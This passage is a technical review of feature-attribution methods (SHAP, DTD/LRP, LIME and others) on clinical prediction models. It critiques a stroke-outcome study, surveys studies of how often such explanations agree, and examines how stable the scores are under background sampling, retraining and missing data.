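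Even so, the factors imply that the other features account for 13 percent of the variance in age and 22 percent in severity, but 48 percent in sex. The rankings thus agreed on the two features with the least overlap and disagreed on the one with the most. (Some software inflates these factors for yes/no columns by leaving out the constant term, so the overlap for sex may be smaller than it looks.)

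### From individual scores to a ranking

A global ranking depends on how the analyst combines the patients' scores, and Zihni and colleagues combined them differently for the two methods. For the trees, they describe averaging each feature's SHAP values over the patients, and they mention absolute values only later, when rescaling the averages to add up to one.

Taken literally, that order lets positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose diabetes adds 1 to the raw score and, as in this study, a quarter of the patients have it. With all the patients as background, the SHAP value for diabetes is +0.75 for those who have it and −0.25 for those who don't. The average is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, which would rank diabetes last. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.375.

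For marginal SHAP, the cancellation is exact in any model if the background sample contains the same patients whose predictions are being explained. Each pair of patients is then compared twice, once with each patient as the reference, and swapping the two reverses the sign of every score.

The trees' plausible ranking suggests, but does not prove, that the researchers took absolute values before averaging. Half of the patients in the training sets had bad outcomes, compared with 28 percent of all the patients. If the researchers used the training set as the background and explained predictions for patients in the test set, the explained patients would tend to be younger and have milder strokes than the background patients. The signed values for age and severity would then not cancel out when averaged, so these two features could still rank highest.

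For the network, Zihni and colleagues averaged the DTD scores across patients, weighting each patient by the probability the network had given to the outcome that occurred. If the predicted risk of a bad outcome was 90 percent, the patient's scores got a weight of 0.9 if the outcome was bad and 0.1 if it was good. Zihni and colleagues describe this as weighting by confidence, but confident wrong predictions get little weight. The ranking therefore mainly reflects the network's correct predictions and is less useful to a developer who wants to know what drove its errors.

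Such weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose age scores 0.6 and diabetes 0.3 for one patient, and age scores 0.2 and diabetes 0.6 for another. Diabetes has the higher plain average, 0.45 against 0.40. If the first patient's weight is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2, the weighted scores average 0.29 for age and about 0.20 for diabetes, so age ranks first. The SHAP average did not use such weights.

The DTD scores also depend on which output they explain. The network produced one raw score for a good outcome and one for a bad outcome, and the softmax function converted them into probabilities that depend only on the difference between the two. If the raw score is 3 for a bad outcome and 1 for a good one, the predicted risk is 88 percent, and it would be the same if the scores were 12 and 10. A feature that raises both scores equally has no effect on the prediction, but DTD could still give it a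 large share of the credit if it explains only one of the scores.

Zihni and colleagues do not specify which output they started from or which DTD software they used. iNNvestigate, a package that includes DTD, explains the most active output by default. With that setting, the scores would explain a predicted good outcome for low-risk patients but a predicted bad outcome for high-risk patients, and the average would mix the two.

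### Negative inputs and the z+ rule

Zihni and colleagues give the z+ rule and describe applying it from the output down to the inputs. Their standardized inputs could be negative, but the rule is derived for inputs that are zero or positive. The same restriction appears in the documentation for iNNvestigate, which has a separate version of DTD for inputs with known bounds.

Negative inputs can produce extreme scores. The z+ rule multiplies each input that has a positive weight by that weight and divides by the sum of the results. With standardized data, this sum can be close to zero while the neuron is active. For example, the invented network outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃). For a patient with a scaled age of −0.9, a severity of 1 and a treatment value of −0.5 (standardizing turns "untreated" into a negative number), the output is −0.9 + 1 + 1 = 1.1. The inputs with positive weights contribute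 only −0.9 + 1 = 0.1 of this, so the z+ rule gives age −9.9 and severity 11. Treatment gets 0, although being untreated raised the sum as much as severity did.

Zihni and colleagues describe their rule as the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, but that rule differs from their printed formula when inputs are negative. The αβ rule separates the products of inputs and weights by sign, rather than the weights alone. For the patient just described, it assigns 0 to age and 0.55 each to severity and treatment.

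Scores like −9.9 and 11 would make the averages unstable, yet the DTD ranking was the most stable in the study. Such scores were therefore probably rare, or the code handled the input layer differently, perhaps with the w² or zB rule. Zihni and colleagues made their code public, so a replication should first check which rule the code applies to the input layer.

### Small error bars

The DTD ranking varied little over the 50 splits, but this does not show that it was accurate. A rule that always gave each of the seven features one seventh of the total would not vary at all. Insensitivity to later layers, which Sixt and Landgraf discuss, would also keep scores stable, but this network had only one hidden layer, so the ranking may have been stable for another reason.

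One possible explanation is that Zihni and colleagues trained their networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons and discourages a network from depending on any one of them. This could make networks trained on different splits more alike, regardless of which method is used to explain them. The reported variation combines the effects of choosing patients, training a model and explaining it, so it does not measure the stability of DTD alone.

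The splits also reused the same 314 patients. Before the researchers dropped any good-outcome patients, two training sets shared about 80 percent of their patients on average. The error bars therefore probably understate how much a ranking would change with patients from another hospital.

### Later accounts of the study

*Moving Toward Explainable Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Zihni, McGarry and Kelleher, 2021), a book chapter led by the study's first author, presents the results with fewer qualifications. It reports that all the models ranked age and severity as the top two features, omitting the exception for the plain logistic regression, and does not discuss the unexpected result for diabetes. Zihni and colleagues value both explanation methods for giving scores for each patient, although the original study compared only averages. They do warn that post-hoc explanations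 are approximations and cannot make a network fully transparent.

The chapter also cites a separate stroke study that ranked features for five kinds of model, including random forests and logistic regression, and found the same top two features, age and severity. This is further evidence that both matter for stroke outcomes, but it isn't evidence about DTD because none of those models was a neural network.

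In *From Explanation to Clinical Feasibility*, a systematic review of stroke decision support, Liu and Sharef write that researchers typically study explanation methods separately rather than comparing them. These methods include SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations (which describe what would have to change for a different prediction).

### Separating the method from the model

An experiment to separate the two would need little more than the original data and code. Researchers would keep each of the 50 trained networks fixed and use both methods to explain its predictions for the same test patients. They should explain the difference between the two raw scores, because the probability depends only on that difference. Since DTD cannot handle negative outputs, both methods would explain "bad minus good" for patients with a predicted risk above 50 percent and "good minus bad" for the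 others.

SHAP would need no approximation, because seven features have only 128 subsets. With 250 training records as background, exact marginal scores would take 32,000 evaluations per patient, or about two million for a test set of 63. An ordinary computer can do this quickly for such a small network. The researchers would run DTD separately with the w² rule at the input layer, with the zB rule and stated bounds, and with the z+ rule as printed. They would also report how much relevance went to the biases.

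They would then compare signs and rankings patient by patient before computing averages. For the global rankings, they would use the unweighted mean of the absolute scores for both methods. Retraining the network on the same split from different starting weights would show how much of the variation comes from training and how much from the choice of patients.

SHAP should also explain the trees and the logistic regressions, with the same background data and on the raw-score scale. If SHAP rates diabetes as important as age in the network but not in the trees, the network relied on diabetes more than the trees did. If SHAP rates diabetes well below age in the network while DTD still rates them equally, the difference comes from the methods.

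That comparison would show where the methods disagree, but not which one is right. To test that, researchers could run a simulation like those in the previous section, using the 314 real patient records but replacing only the outcomes with ones generated from a known formula. The features would then keep their real distributions and correlations.

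## Comparisons of methods on the same real records

Other researchers have applied several methods to one trained model and measured how much the explanations agree, unlike Zihni and colleagues in the stroke study. The amount of agreement they found depends heavily on the measure they used.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues developed six measures from what data scientists had told them about disagreement between explanations. The invented scores below, ranked by absolute value, show how the measures work.

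| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Severity | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Treatment | −0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Sex | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only the k highest-ranked features, with k = 3 here. The other two use any set of features the analyst chooses, in this case all five. The last column gives the average result for two random rankings.

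| Measure | Definition | This case | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that appears in both lists | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top k with the same rank in both | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 | depends on the signs |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k with the same rank and sign | 1/3 | depends on the signs |
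| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Age and treatment each move by two places, so the coefficient is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

The two explanations have the same top three features but give only one of them the same rank, so how much they agree depends on whether the measure counts shared features or shared ranks. It also depends on k. Feature agreement is 0 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, and it must be 1 for k = 5 because there are only five features.

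Sign agreement is a poor measure for comparing DTD with SHAP. When DTD's conditions hold, its scores are never negative, so every feature with a negative SHAP score counts as a disagreement, whatever the network computes.

### Krishna and colleagues' comparison

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input), gradient × input and integrated gradients. They did not include DTD or LRP, although gradient × input gives the same scores as LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases.

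Two of their four datasets were tables. COMPAS has 7 features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether a commercial risk tool had rated the defendant high-risk. German Credit has 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. The other two datasets contained news articles and photographs. Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each table, and used one network for the articles and one for the photographs. (They give the number of models as eight, although this list comes to ten.)

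For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Sampling error in SHAP cannot explain this, because with seven features KernelSHAP could cover all 128 subsets and return exact Shapley values. Scores for feature agreement looked somewhat better than those for the other measures, but Krishna and colleagues computed feature agreement for the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists share 71 percent of their features on average.

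Among the slope-based methods, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs did not agree with each other. This held even for logistic regression. For example, if a model's weights are 1 and 0.5 and a person's values are 1 and 4, the gradient ranks the feature with weight 1 first, while gradient × input gives scores of 1 and 2 and reverses the order. Part of the reported disagreement therefore comes from comparing different quantities, since the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature and gradient × input measures the feature's contribution.

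Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as strong for the neural network as for the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features and more complex models both increase disagreement. How the analyst defines a feature may matter even more. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, with whole regions of the image as features, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, with single pixels as features.

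### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68 percent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this figure is not an estimate of how often methods disagree in practice.

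When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose it 66.7 percent of the time, but they chose gradient × input in only 7.0 percent of its comparisons. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Another 32 percent were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Such reasoning would favor SHAP over DTD on a table of patient data, regardless of what the network had learned.

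Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's figure of 86 percent for practitioners who use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### COMPAS again, with another measure

Koenen and Wright also used the COMPAS data in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They trained a network to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Krishna and colleagues had used that variable as an input, so the two comparisons involve different prediction tasks.

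The methods' rankings for individual defendants showed the same disagreement as before. But each feature's scores from two methods correlated well across all defendants, except for methods that report plain gradients.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a risk score is age plus severity, and three patients have the values (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). With a reference of (0, 0), the SHAP scores equal these values, and age ranks first for every patient. With a reference of (2, 0), the scores are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and severity ranks first for every patient. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 for each feature, even though changing the reference changes the top-ranked feature for every patient.

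The example shows how references alone can produce a disagreement, as Koenen and Wright argue. This is reassuring for a researcher who studies how one feature's effect varies over a population, but a doctor who looks at one patient at a time and sees only the ranking would still get two different main reasons.

### Training a network so that explanations agree

Another response is to train the network so that its attributions agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a training penalty that grows as two attributions for the same record become less correlated. A setting between 0 and 1 weights this penalty against prediction errors. They penalized disagreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, because training needs attributions that can be differentiated.

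The tests of this idea used three tables with six or seven features each, about bank marketing, house prices and electricity. On the housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two penalized methods rose from 87 to 96 percent on new records. It also rose for methods not used in training, for example from 56 to 79 percent between SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points on the electricity data, but stayed more accurate than linear models.

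Explanations could agree merely because the network had made them all uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers and counted how often one of them ranked among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, this fell slightly, from 11.8 to 9.1 percent of records. For SmoothGrad on the marketing data, it fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent.

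The penalty also made the networks more nearly linear. Greater linearity was not enough by itself, since penalizing large weights had a similar effect on linearity but hardly improved agreement. There is little reason to expect such training to reconcile SHAP with DTD, because SHAP and DTD's z+ rule can differ even for a perfectly linear model. Retraining also produces a different network, so it cannot show which explanation was right for the original one.

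### SHAP and LRP on insurance claims

Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, compared SHAP with LRP on sequences of medical events such as diagnoses and procedures. They trained boosted trees, which saw only how often each event occurred, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads events in order. They explained the trees with SHAP, and the LSTM with SHAP, LRP and attention (weights the network computes to focus on particular events). They do not state which LRP rule they used, so readers cannot tell how closely it resembled DTD.

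Two of the datasets were artificial. Each patient had up to 30 events. Of the 45 possible event types, 20 raised the risk of a bad outcome, 10 lowered it and 15 had no effect. For instance, two severe diagnoses and one milder one gave a 90 percent chance of a bad outcome, while two protective treatments gave 10 percent. In one dataset the order of events did not matter, and in the other recent events counted more.

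The third dataset came from Medicare, the American public insurance program, and had 1.4 million training records and about 1,000 types of event. The task was to predict infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Cheong and colleagues had no ground truth for this dataset, so they used a list of known risk factors from the literature and from clinicians.

They scored each explanation by how many of a patient's N true drivers, or known risk factors, were among its N top-ranked events.

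| Data | SHAP, trees | SHAP, LSTM | LRP, LSTM | Simple attention, LSTM | Self-attention, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, order irrelevant | 0.79 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.178 | 0.85 |
| Artificial, recent events count more | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.117 | 0.526 |
| Medicare | 0.45 | 0.305 | 0.264 | 0.017 | not tested |

Cheong and colleagues conclude that an LSTM with SHAP or LRP gives better explanations than boosted trees do. Their results on artificial data support this less strongly than they seem to, because the two kinds of model were scored differently. For the trees, all 45 event types counted as features and 30 of them as drivers, so a random ranking would score 0.67. For the LSTM, only the events in the patient's own record counted as features, and at most three of them were drivers. The trees' score of 0.79 is a small improvement on chance and is not comparable with the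 LSTM's 0.993.

The study did not compare SHAP directly with LRP, but its averages set a lower limit on their agreement. If two lists each contain 99.3 percent of the same drivers, they must share at least 98.6 percent of their entries. For the data in which recent events count more, the limit is 62 percent. For Medicare there is no limit, because two lists that each contain less than a third of the risk factors may have nothing in common. The agreement is therefore firmly established only where the task was easy and artificial.

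The global rankings differed. Where the order of events was irrelevant, SHAP ranked the severe and protective events together at the top, as the design of the data implied. LRP ranked the severe events first and mixed the protective events with the milder harmful ones. An LRP rule that plays down negative contributions would produce this pattern, but the rule used is unknown, so other explanations are possible.

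Another reason the Medicare results are hard to interpret is that almost half of the event types were on the list of risk factors, so a random selection of 30 would contain nearly 15. The LSTM's top 30 contained 12, and the top 24 for the trees contained only 2. These low counts do not necessarily mean that the explanations were poor. For example, a laboratory test for infectious agents ranked highly but was not on the list, although it is an obvious sign that a doctor suspected an infection.

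### SHAP and LIME for brain injuries

*An Empirical Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Clinical Data* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods, including SHAP and LIME but not DTD or LRP, on data from patients with traumatic brain injury. One model was a support vector machine that used a table of 900 patients. DTD would not have applied to it because it is not a neural network. The second model, an LSTM, used monitoring data from 16 patients.

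Nayebi and colleagues describe the SHAP and LIME results as extremely similar. Their evidence from the table is one patient, for whom seven of SHAP's eight most important features were also among LIME's. This is high feature agreement, but it doesn't show whether both methods ranked the same feature first. On the monitoring data, SHAP gave nearly all the credit for one pressure measurement to the last 12 time steps, whereas LIME spread it over the whole two hours.

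Unlike SHAP and LIME, Anchors looks for if-then rules whose conditions are nearly always sufficient for the prediction. Its results agreed much less with theirs. Only one of the four features in its rules was among those that SHAP and LIME ranked as important for the same patient. Another, magnesium, was not in the top 17 of their global rankings.

The study rated SHAP highest for fidelity because SHAP's scores added up to the model's output of 0.6, while LIME's added up to 0.44. This property, called completeness, is too weak a test of fidelity, since even crude rules can satisfy it.

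### SHAP and DTD on the same hospital network

Unlike the stroke study, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) applied SHAP and DTD to the same fully connected network, for each of two tables from Australian hospitals, in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. One table held vital signs of adults on hospital wards, from which the network predicted an alert for deterioration within the next eight hours. The other held administrative records of children, from which the network predicted readmission within 30 days. They also trained boosted trees on both tables and explained them with SHAP.

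For the global rankings, they averaged absolute scores for both methods, which avoids one of the mismatches in the stroke study. They computed the DTD scores with a version of iNNvestigate they had adapted for numerical inputs. Their methods section does not specify the DTD rule, the SHAP variant or the background sample, so it is unclear how much these choices affected the results. The table lists the top five features for the network from the first of five training runs.

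| Rank | Deterioration, SHAP | Deterioration, DTD | Readmission, SHAP | Readmission, DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oxygen saturation | number of vital signs recorded | previous inpatient stays | previous inpatient stays |
| 2 | length of stay | length of stay | number of different pathology tests | number of different pathology tests |
| 3 | systolic blood pressure | oxygen saturation | elective status not assigned | admission source "broader" |
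| 4 | number of vital signs recorded | systolic blood pressure | length of stay, squared | length of stay, squared |
| 5 | oxygen flow rate | oxygen flow rate | emergency admission | admitted from emergency department |

For deterioration, SHAP and DTD chose the same five features (feature agreement of 1) but gave only two of them the same rank (rank agreement of 0.4). For readmission, they shared only three features, all at the same rank, so feature agreement and rank agreement were both 0.6. The readmission lists may be more similar than they look. Emergency admissions mostly come through the emergency department, so two of the features that differ probably describe many of the same children.

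Changing the model had at least as much effect as changing the method. Under SHAP, the trees and the network shared four of their top five features for deterioration and three for readmission. SHAP and DTD, when both were applied to the network, shared all five for deterioration and three for readmission. This evidence covers only one training run and the top five features for two outcomes, but it supports the suspicion that the stroke study's different rankings of diabetes could have come from its models.

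Although the global lists for deterioration were nearly identical, the explanations for individual patients rarely matched beyond the top feature. Among patients whose deterioration the models predicted correctly, all the explanations had the same top feature in 84 percent of cases, the same top two, in either order, in 20 percent, and the same top three in less than 3 percent. For readmission, the figures were 55 percent for the top feature and less than 1 percent for the top two. These percentages include SHAP on the trees, so they do not isolate the difference between SHAP and DTD.

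Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. When Brankovic and colleagues counted all columns derived from the same vital sign as one feature, agreement on the top feature fell from 84 to 82 percent. It should have stayed the same or risen, because methods that pick the same column also pick the same vital sign.

Another of their results allows a direct comparison. On the deterioration network, an administrative column such as length of stay was the top feature for 13 percent of correctly predicted patients according to SHAP, but only 2.7 percent according to DTD. The two methods must therefore have ranked different features first for at least 10 percent of these patients. For SHAP on the trees, an administrative column was the top feature for 37 percent. If all three percentages referred to the same patients, the three explanations could have agreed on the top feature for at most about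 66 percent of them, so the figure of 84 percent presumably comes from a different selection of patients.

Brankovic and colleagues did not compare the signs of SHAP and DTD scores because all the DTD scores were positive, so their study cannot show how often a value lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP but received a positive score from DTD. They also left out rank agreement, on the advice of a clinician who considered the exact order of features uninformative when vital signs depend on one another. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed considered the order informative.

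### Checks before declaring a disagreement

In their survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey propose an order of checks for anyone who finds that two methods disagree:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same definition of a feature.
2. Compare their value functions and references.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with more samples or steps.
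4. Report a real disagreement only if the earlier checks reveal no difference that could account for it.

With a patient table, the output may be the raw score, the probability or one of several raw scores. The definition of a feature is easy to overlook. Length of stay and its square are separate columns in the readmission data, but a doctor would regard them as one feature. Adding their scores before ranking could change the top five. Koenen and Wright added up the scores of all the columns that encoded one category in the same way.

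Many published disagreements would fail the second check. Sarpong and Commey's example is the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, which compute such different quantities that agreement would be strange. The third check is simple for SHAP when a table has few enough columns to compute exact values. DTD does not use sampling, so more computing time does not make it more accurate, but it is still approximate because it assumes a constant factor in each hidden layer.

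SHAP and DTD cannot fully pass the second check in a deep network, because DTD has no value function and its root points may not correspond to a single patient record that SHAP could use as a reference. Under the protocol's strict standard, a difference between them would then never count as a real disagreement, even if one method attributed an alert mainly to a patient's oxygen saturation and the other to the length of stay. The checks are still useful, because they can rule out a mismatch in outputs, a split feature or a sampling error before anyone traces the difference to how the methods define a contribution.

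## How repeatable and clinically plausible the scores are on patient data

A single method can also give a patient different scores if an analyst draws a new background sample, retrains the network or fills in missing values differently, even though nothing about the patient has changed. Researchers have tested this on patient data mostly for SHAP, and rarely for DTD or LRP. They have separately studied whether physicians find the scores medically sensible. Scores can be both stable and medically sensible and still misrepresent how the network made its prediction.

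### Drawing a new background sample

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much DeepSHAP scores depend on which records are in the background sample. They used 44,918 intensive-care admissions, 3,958 of which ended in death. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, predicted death from age, vital signs and laboratory values. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 records, they drew 100 random samples and used each sample to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 admissions. The network stayed the same, so all the variation in scores came from the choice of background records.

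In theory, using ten times as many background records should cut the variance of a score to about a tenth and the typical size of its fluctuations to about a third. For age, the variance summed over all the explained admissions fell from 153 to 11. For the other variables, it fell by factors of 5 to 23.

Yuan and colleagues also made a global ranking from each background sample, split it into quarters and compared the rankings in pairs using the Jaccard index and BLEU. The Jaccard index is the number of variables that both rankings place in a given quarter, divided by the number that at least one of them places there. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures whether neighboring variables appear in the same order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

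| Quarter of the ranking | Jaccard, 100 records | Jaccard, 1,000 records | BLEU, 100 records | BLEU, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| second | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| third | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| bottom | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |

The variables in the top quarter were nearly always the same, but their order varied. This version of BLEU takes the fourth root of the share of matching neighbors, so even one match scores about 0.7. An average of 0.478 therefore means that roughly 30 to 50 percent of the pairs of rankings had no matching neighbors in the top quarter. The documentation for the SHAP software suggests 100 background records, so when a paper calls a laboratory value the third most important predictor, that rank may be due to which records happened to be drawn.

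Yuan and colleagues advise using as many background records as computing resources allow, even the whole training set. Using the whole set is easy with a few hundred patients and removes the variation caused by sampling background records. The study did not report how often the top feature changed for an individual patient, which is what a doctor would notice.

A larger background sample makes the scores more precise but does not determine whom the patient should be compared with. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues for balancing the outcomes in the background sample, which would change the comparison. In the intensive-care data, balancing would raise the share of deaths in the background from 9 to 50 percent. The starting value would also rise, so the scores of a patient at average risk would add up to a negative number.

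DTD and LRP use no background sample, so they have no variation of this kind.

### Weak models and small tables

Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) found in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* that the reason for a model's low accuracy matters more than the low accuracy itself when deciding whether to interpret its feature ranking. Researchers often interpret rankings only from models with high accuracy. The study used random forests and their built-in Gini importance, which measures how well splits on a feature separate the outcomes. It did not test SHAP, but a shortage of data limits what any model can learn, so the main result probably applies more widely.

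They made models worse by removing either patient records or features (the most important first), then checked how far the feature ranking moved. On three artificial tables with 10,000 records and 20 independent features, the remaining features largely kept their order when others were removed, even when the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Removing records disrupted the ranking, especially once the AUC fell below about 0.8. In one of these tables, a model with only 10 features had an AUC of 0.62 and still clearly separated the importance scores of neighboring features. A model trained on only 10 records had a higher AUC, 0.68, but its importance scores overlapped so much that the ranking meant little.

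Lee and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. To learn that one yes/no feature matters more than another, a model needs records in which the difference between them decides the outcome. At least one must have only the first feature and at least one only the second. Among d such deciding records, the probability of having both kinds is

1 − 2(3/4)ᵈ + (1/2)ᵈ

which is 12.5 percent for two records and 89 percent for ten. Removing patients reduces d, while removing other features does not.

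The six real medical tables, with 198 to 1,569 patients, gave less clear results. Removing features did less damage than removing patients in three tables and more in the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. When the researchers first dropped correlated features, 16 of 20 comparisons moved towards the result from the artificial data. On real data, they could only measure how far the rankings moved from the original, which may itself have been wrong.

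The stroke study's networks were trained on only about 140 patients, so their accuracy alone does not show that their rankings are reliable. Lee and colleagues suggest removing some patients and retraining. If removing a small number does not hurt performance, the dataset is probably large enough, and any weakness in the model comes from missing features.

Few researchers run such checks. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) reviewed 33 biomedical papers that used SHAP, all published in the first week of April 2024. Only one analyzed the SHAP scores statistically, and it did not do so to validate them. *CLE-SH* also presents software that tests whether features next to each other in a ranking have significantly different scores across patients. But a test on one trained model does not measure how retraining changes the scores. With thousands of patients, a tiny difference can be highly significant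 and still reverse when the model is retrained.

### Retraining the network and changing the model

Brankovic and colleagues trained each of their models five times on the same Australian hospital data and compared the global rankings. SHAP's rankings changed little between training runs, while DTD's were the least consistent of all the methods compared. This fits DTD's dependence on the network's internal weights.

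In the stroke study, by contrast, the DTD ranking varied least, but SHAP and DTD were explaining different models. Brankovic and colleagues' result is the better evidence, though it comes from only five runs and two tables, and few studies have tested DTD this way.

SHAP scores also change when the model does. Brankovic and colleagues compared the signs of each patient's SHAP scores between the network and the boosted trees.

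| Features compared | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| top feature | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| top five | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| all features | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The models nearly always agreed on the direction of the top-ranked feature, but across all features they agreed only about as often as expected by chance. The directions a doctor sees for features far down the list therefore depend on which model the hospital chose.

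*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) compares a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network. On simulated data with ten features, SHAP ranked the two most important features highest for all three models. The study then used records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative to classify patients as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Test accuracies were 92, 93 and 91 percent, respectively. All three models relied most on the Clinical Dementia Rating, an interview-based score of cognitive impairment, but their rankings of the other features differed.

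The study doesn't quantify how much they differed. The comparison was also not quite fair, because the network could not handle missing values and so used only the 737 patients with complete records, while the trees used all 2,422. Some of the difference may therefore come from using different sets of patients.

Lin and Fukuyama also grouped patients by their SHAP scores and found two groups of Alzheimer's patients in the boosted trees. The dementia rating's average SHAP score towards an Alzheimer's prediction was 0.58 in one group and 0.97 in the other. For a short memory and language test, the averages were 0.84 and 0.31. They suggest that the groups might benefit from different treatments. But the network's SHAP scores did not separate the groups, so the division may come from the trees rather than the disease. Even a stable division would not show which treatment works, because SHAP scores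 show only which test the model used.

### Correlated and missing measurements

When two laboratory values rise and fall together, retraining can move credit from one to the other. Suppose a linear network gives two standardized kidney measurements weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after one training run, and 0.2 and 0.8 after another. For a patient whose standardized value is 1 on both, the two networks make the same prediction, but the SHAP scores change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), which reverses the ranking. The scores sum to 1 both times, so an analyst could report the sum as a single score for the pair. The conditional version of SHAP would also share the credit more evenly, with the drawback described earlier.

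Brankovic and colleagues make a similar point about pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Two different sets of top features may point a clinician to the same pattern of deterioration. Some of the instability in published rankings may therefore be harmless in practice, but a ranking that treats each feature separately cannot show which instability is harmless.

Missing values cause another kind of instability, because analysts usually fill them in before training. In one comparison in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024), the mean squared difference from the SHAP scores for complete data rose from 0.005 to 0.041 as the share of missing values rose from 20 to 80 percent. The choice of filling method mattered more as more values were missing. In most experiments, letting boosted trees handle missing values without filling them in first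 moved the SHAP scores furthest from those for complete data.

Replacing missing values with the average is the simplest method and can be the most misleading. In a linear model, a patient with an average value for a feature gets a marginal SHAP score of zero for that feature. If 40 percent of a feature's values are missing at random and are filled in this way, its mean absolute score falls by 40 percent, even if its weight stays the same.

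Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted 40 percent of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines and filled the gaps with averages. The importance of alcohol, the leading feature, dropped drastically, although the prediction error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy could easily have missed this drop.

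The study mainly examined how missing values affect the uncertainty of global SHAP importance. In simulations with 1,000 records, it computed confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time. Filling in each missing value once treats a guess as if it were a measurement, so the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Multiple imputation fills in the table many times with different plausible values and combines the results. In most cases, its intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time. None of these data came from patients, but the statistical problem is the same for a hospital table with missing values.

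Filled-in values are also a problem for DTD. Under the w² rule, an input's share of relevance depends only on the weights, so a filled-in value can receive as much relevance as a measured one.

### Patients near the decision threshold

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, but they do not test this. The instability should depend on which output the analyst explains. The raw score and the probability both change gradually as a patient crosses the boundary, so their SHAP scores need not change abruptly. If the analyst explains the final yes/no decision, a tiny change in one measurement can change the explanation completely.

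Small fluctuations in the raw score look largest on the probability scale when a patient's risk is near 50 percent. The same fluctuation looks nearly three times as large at 50 percent risk as at 90 percent.

DTD scores can also jump at a predicted probability of 50 percent, because iNNvestigate's default setting switches there from explaining a good outcome to explaining a bad one. The scores may all be positive on both sides of 50 percent, so a reader can't tell from their signs that the explained outcome has changed.

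### Physicians' opinions on cardiac arrest

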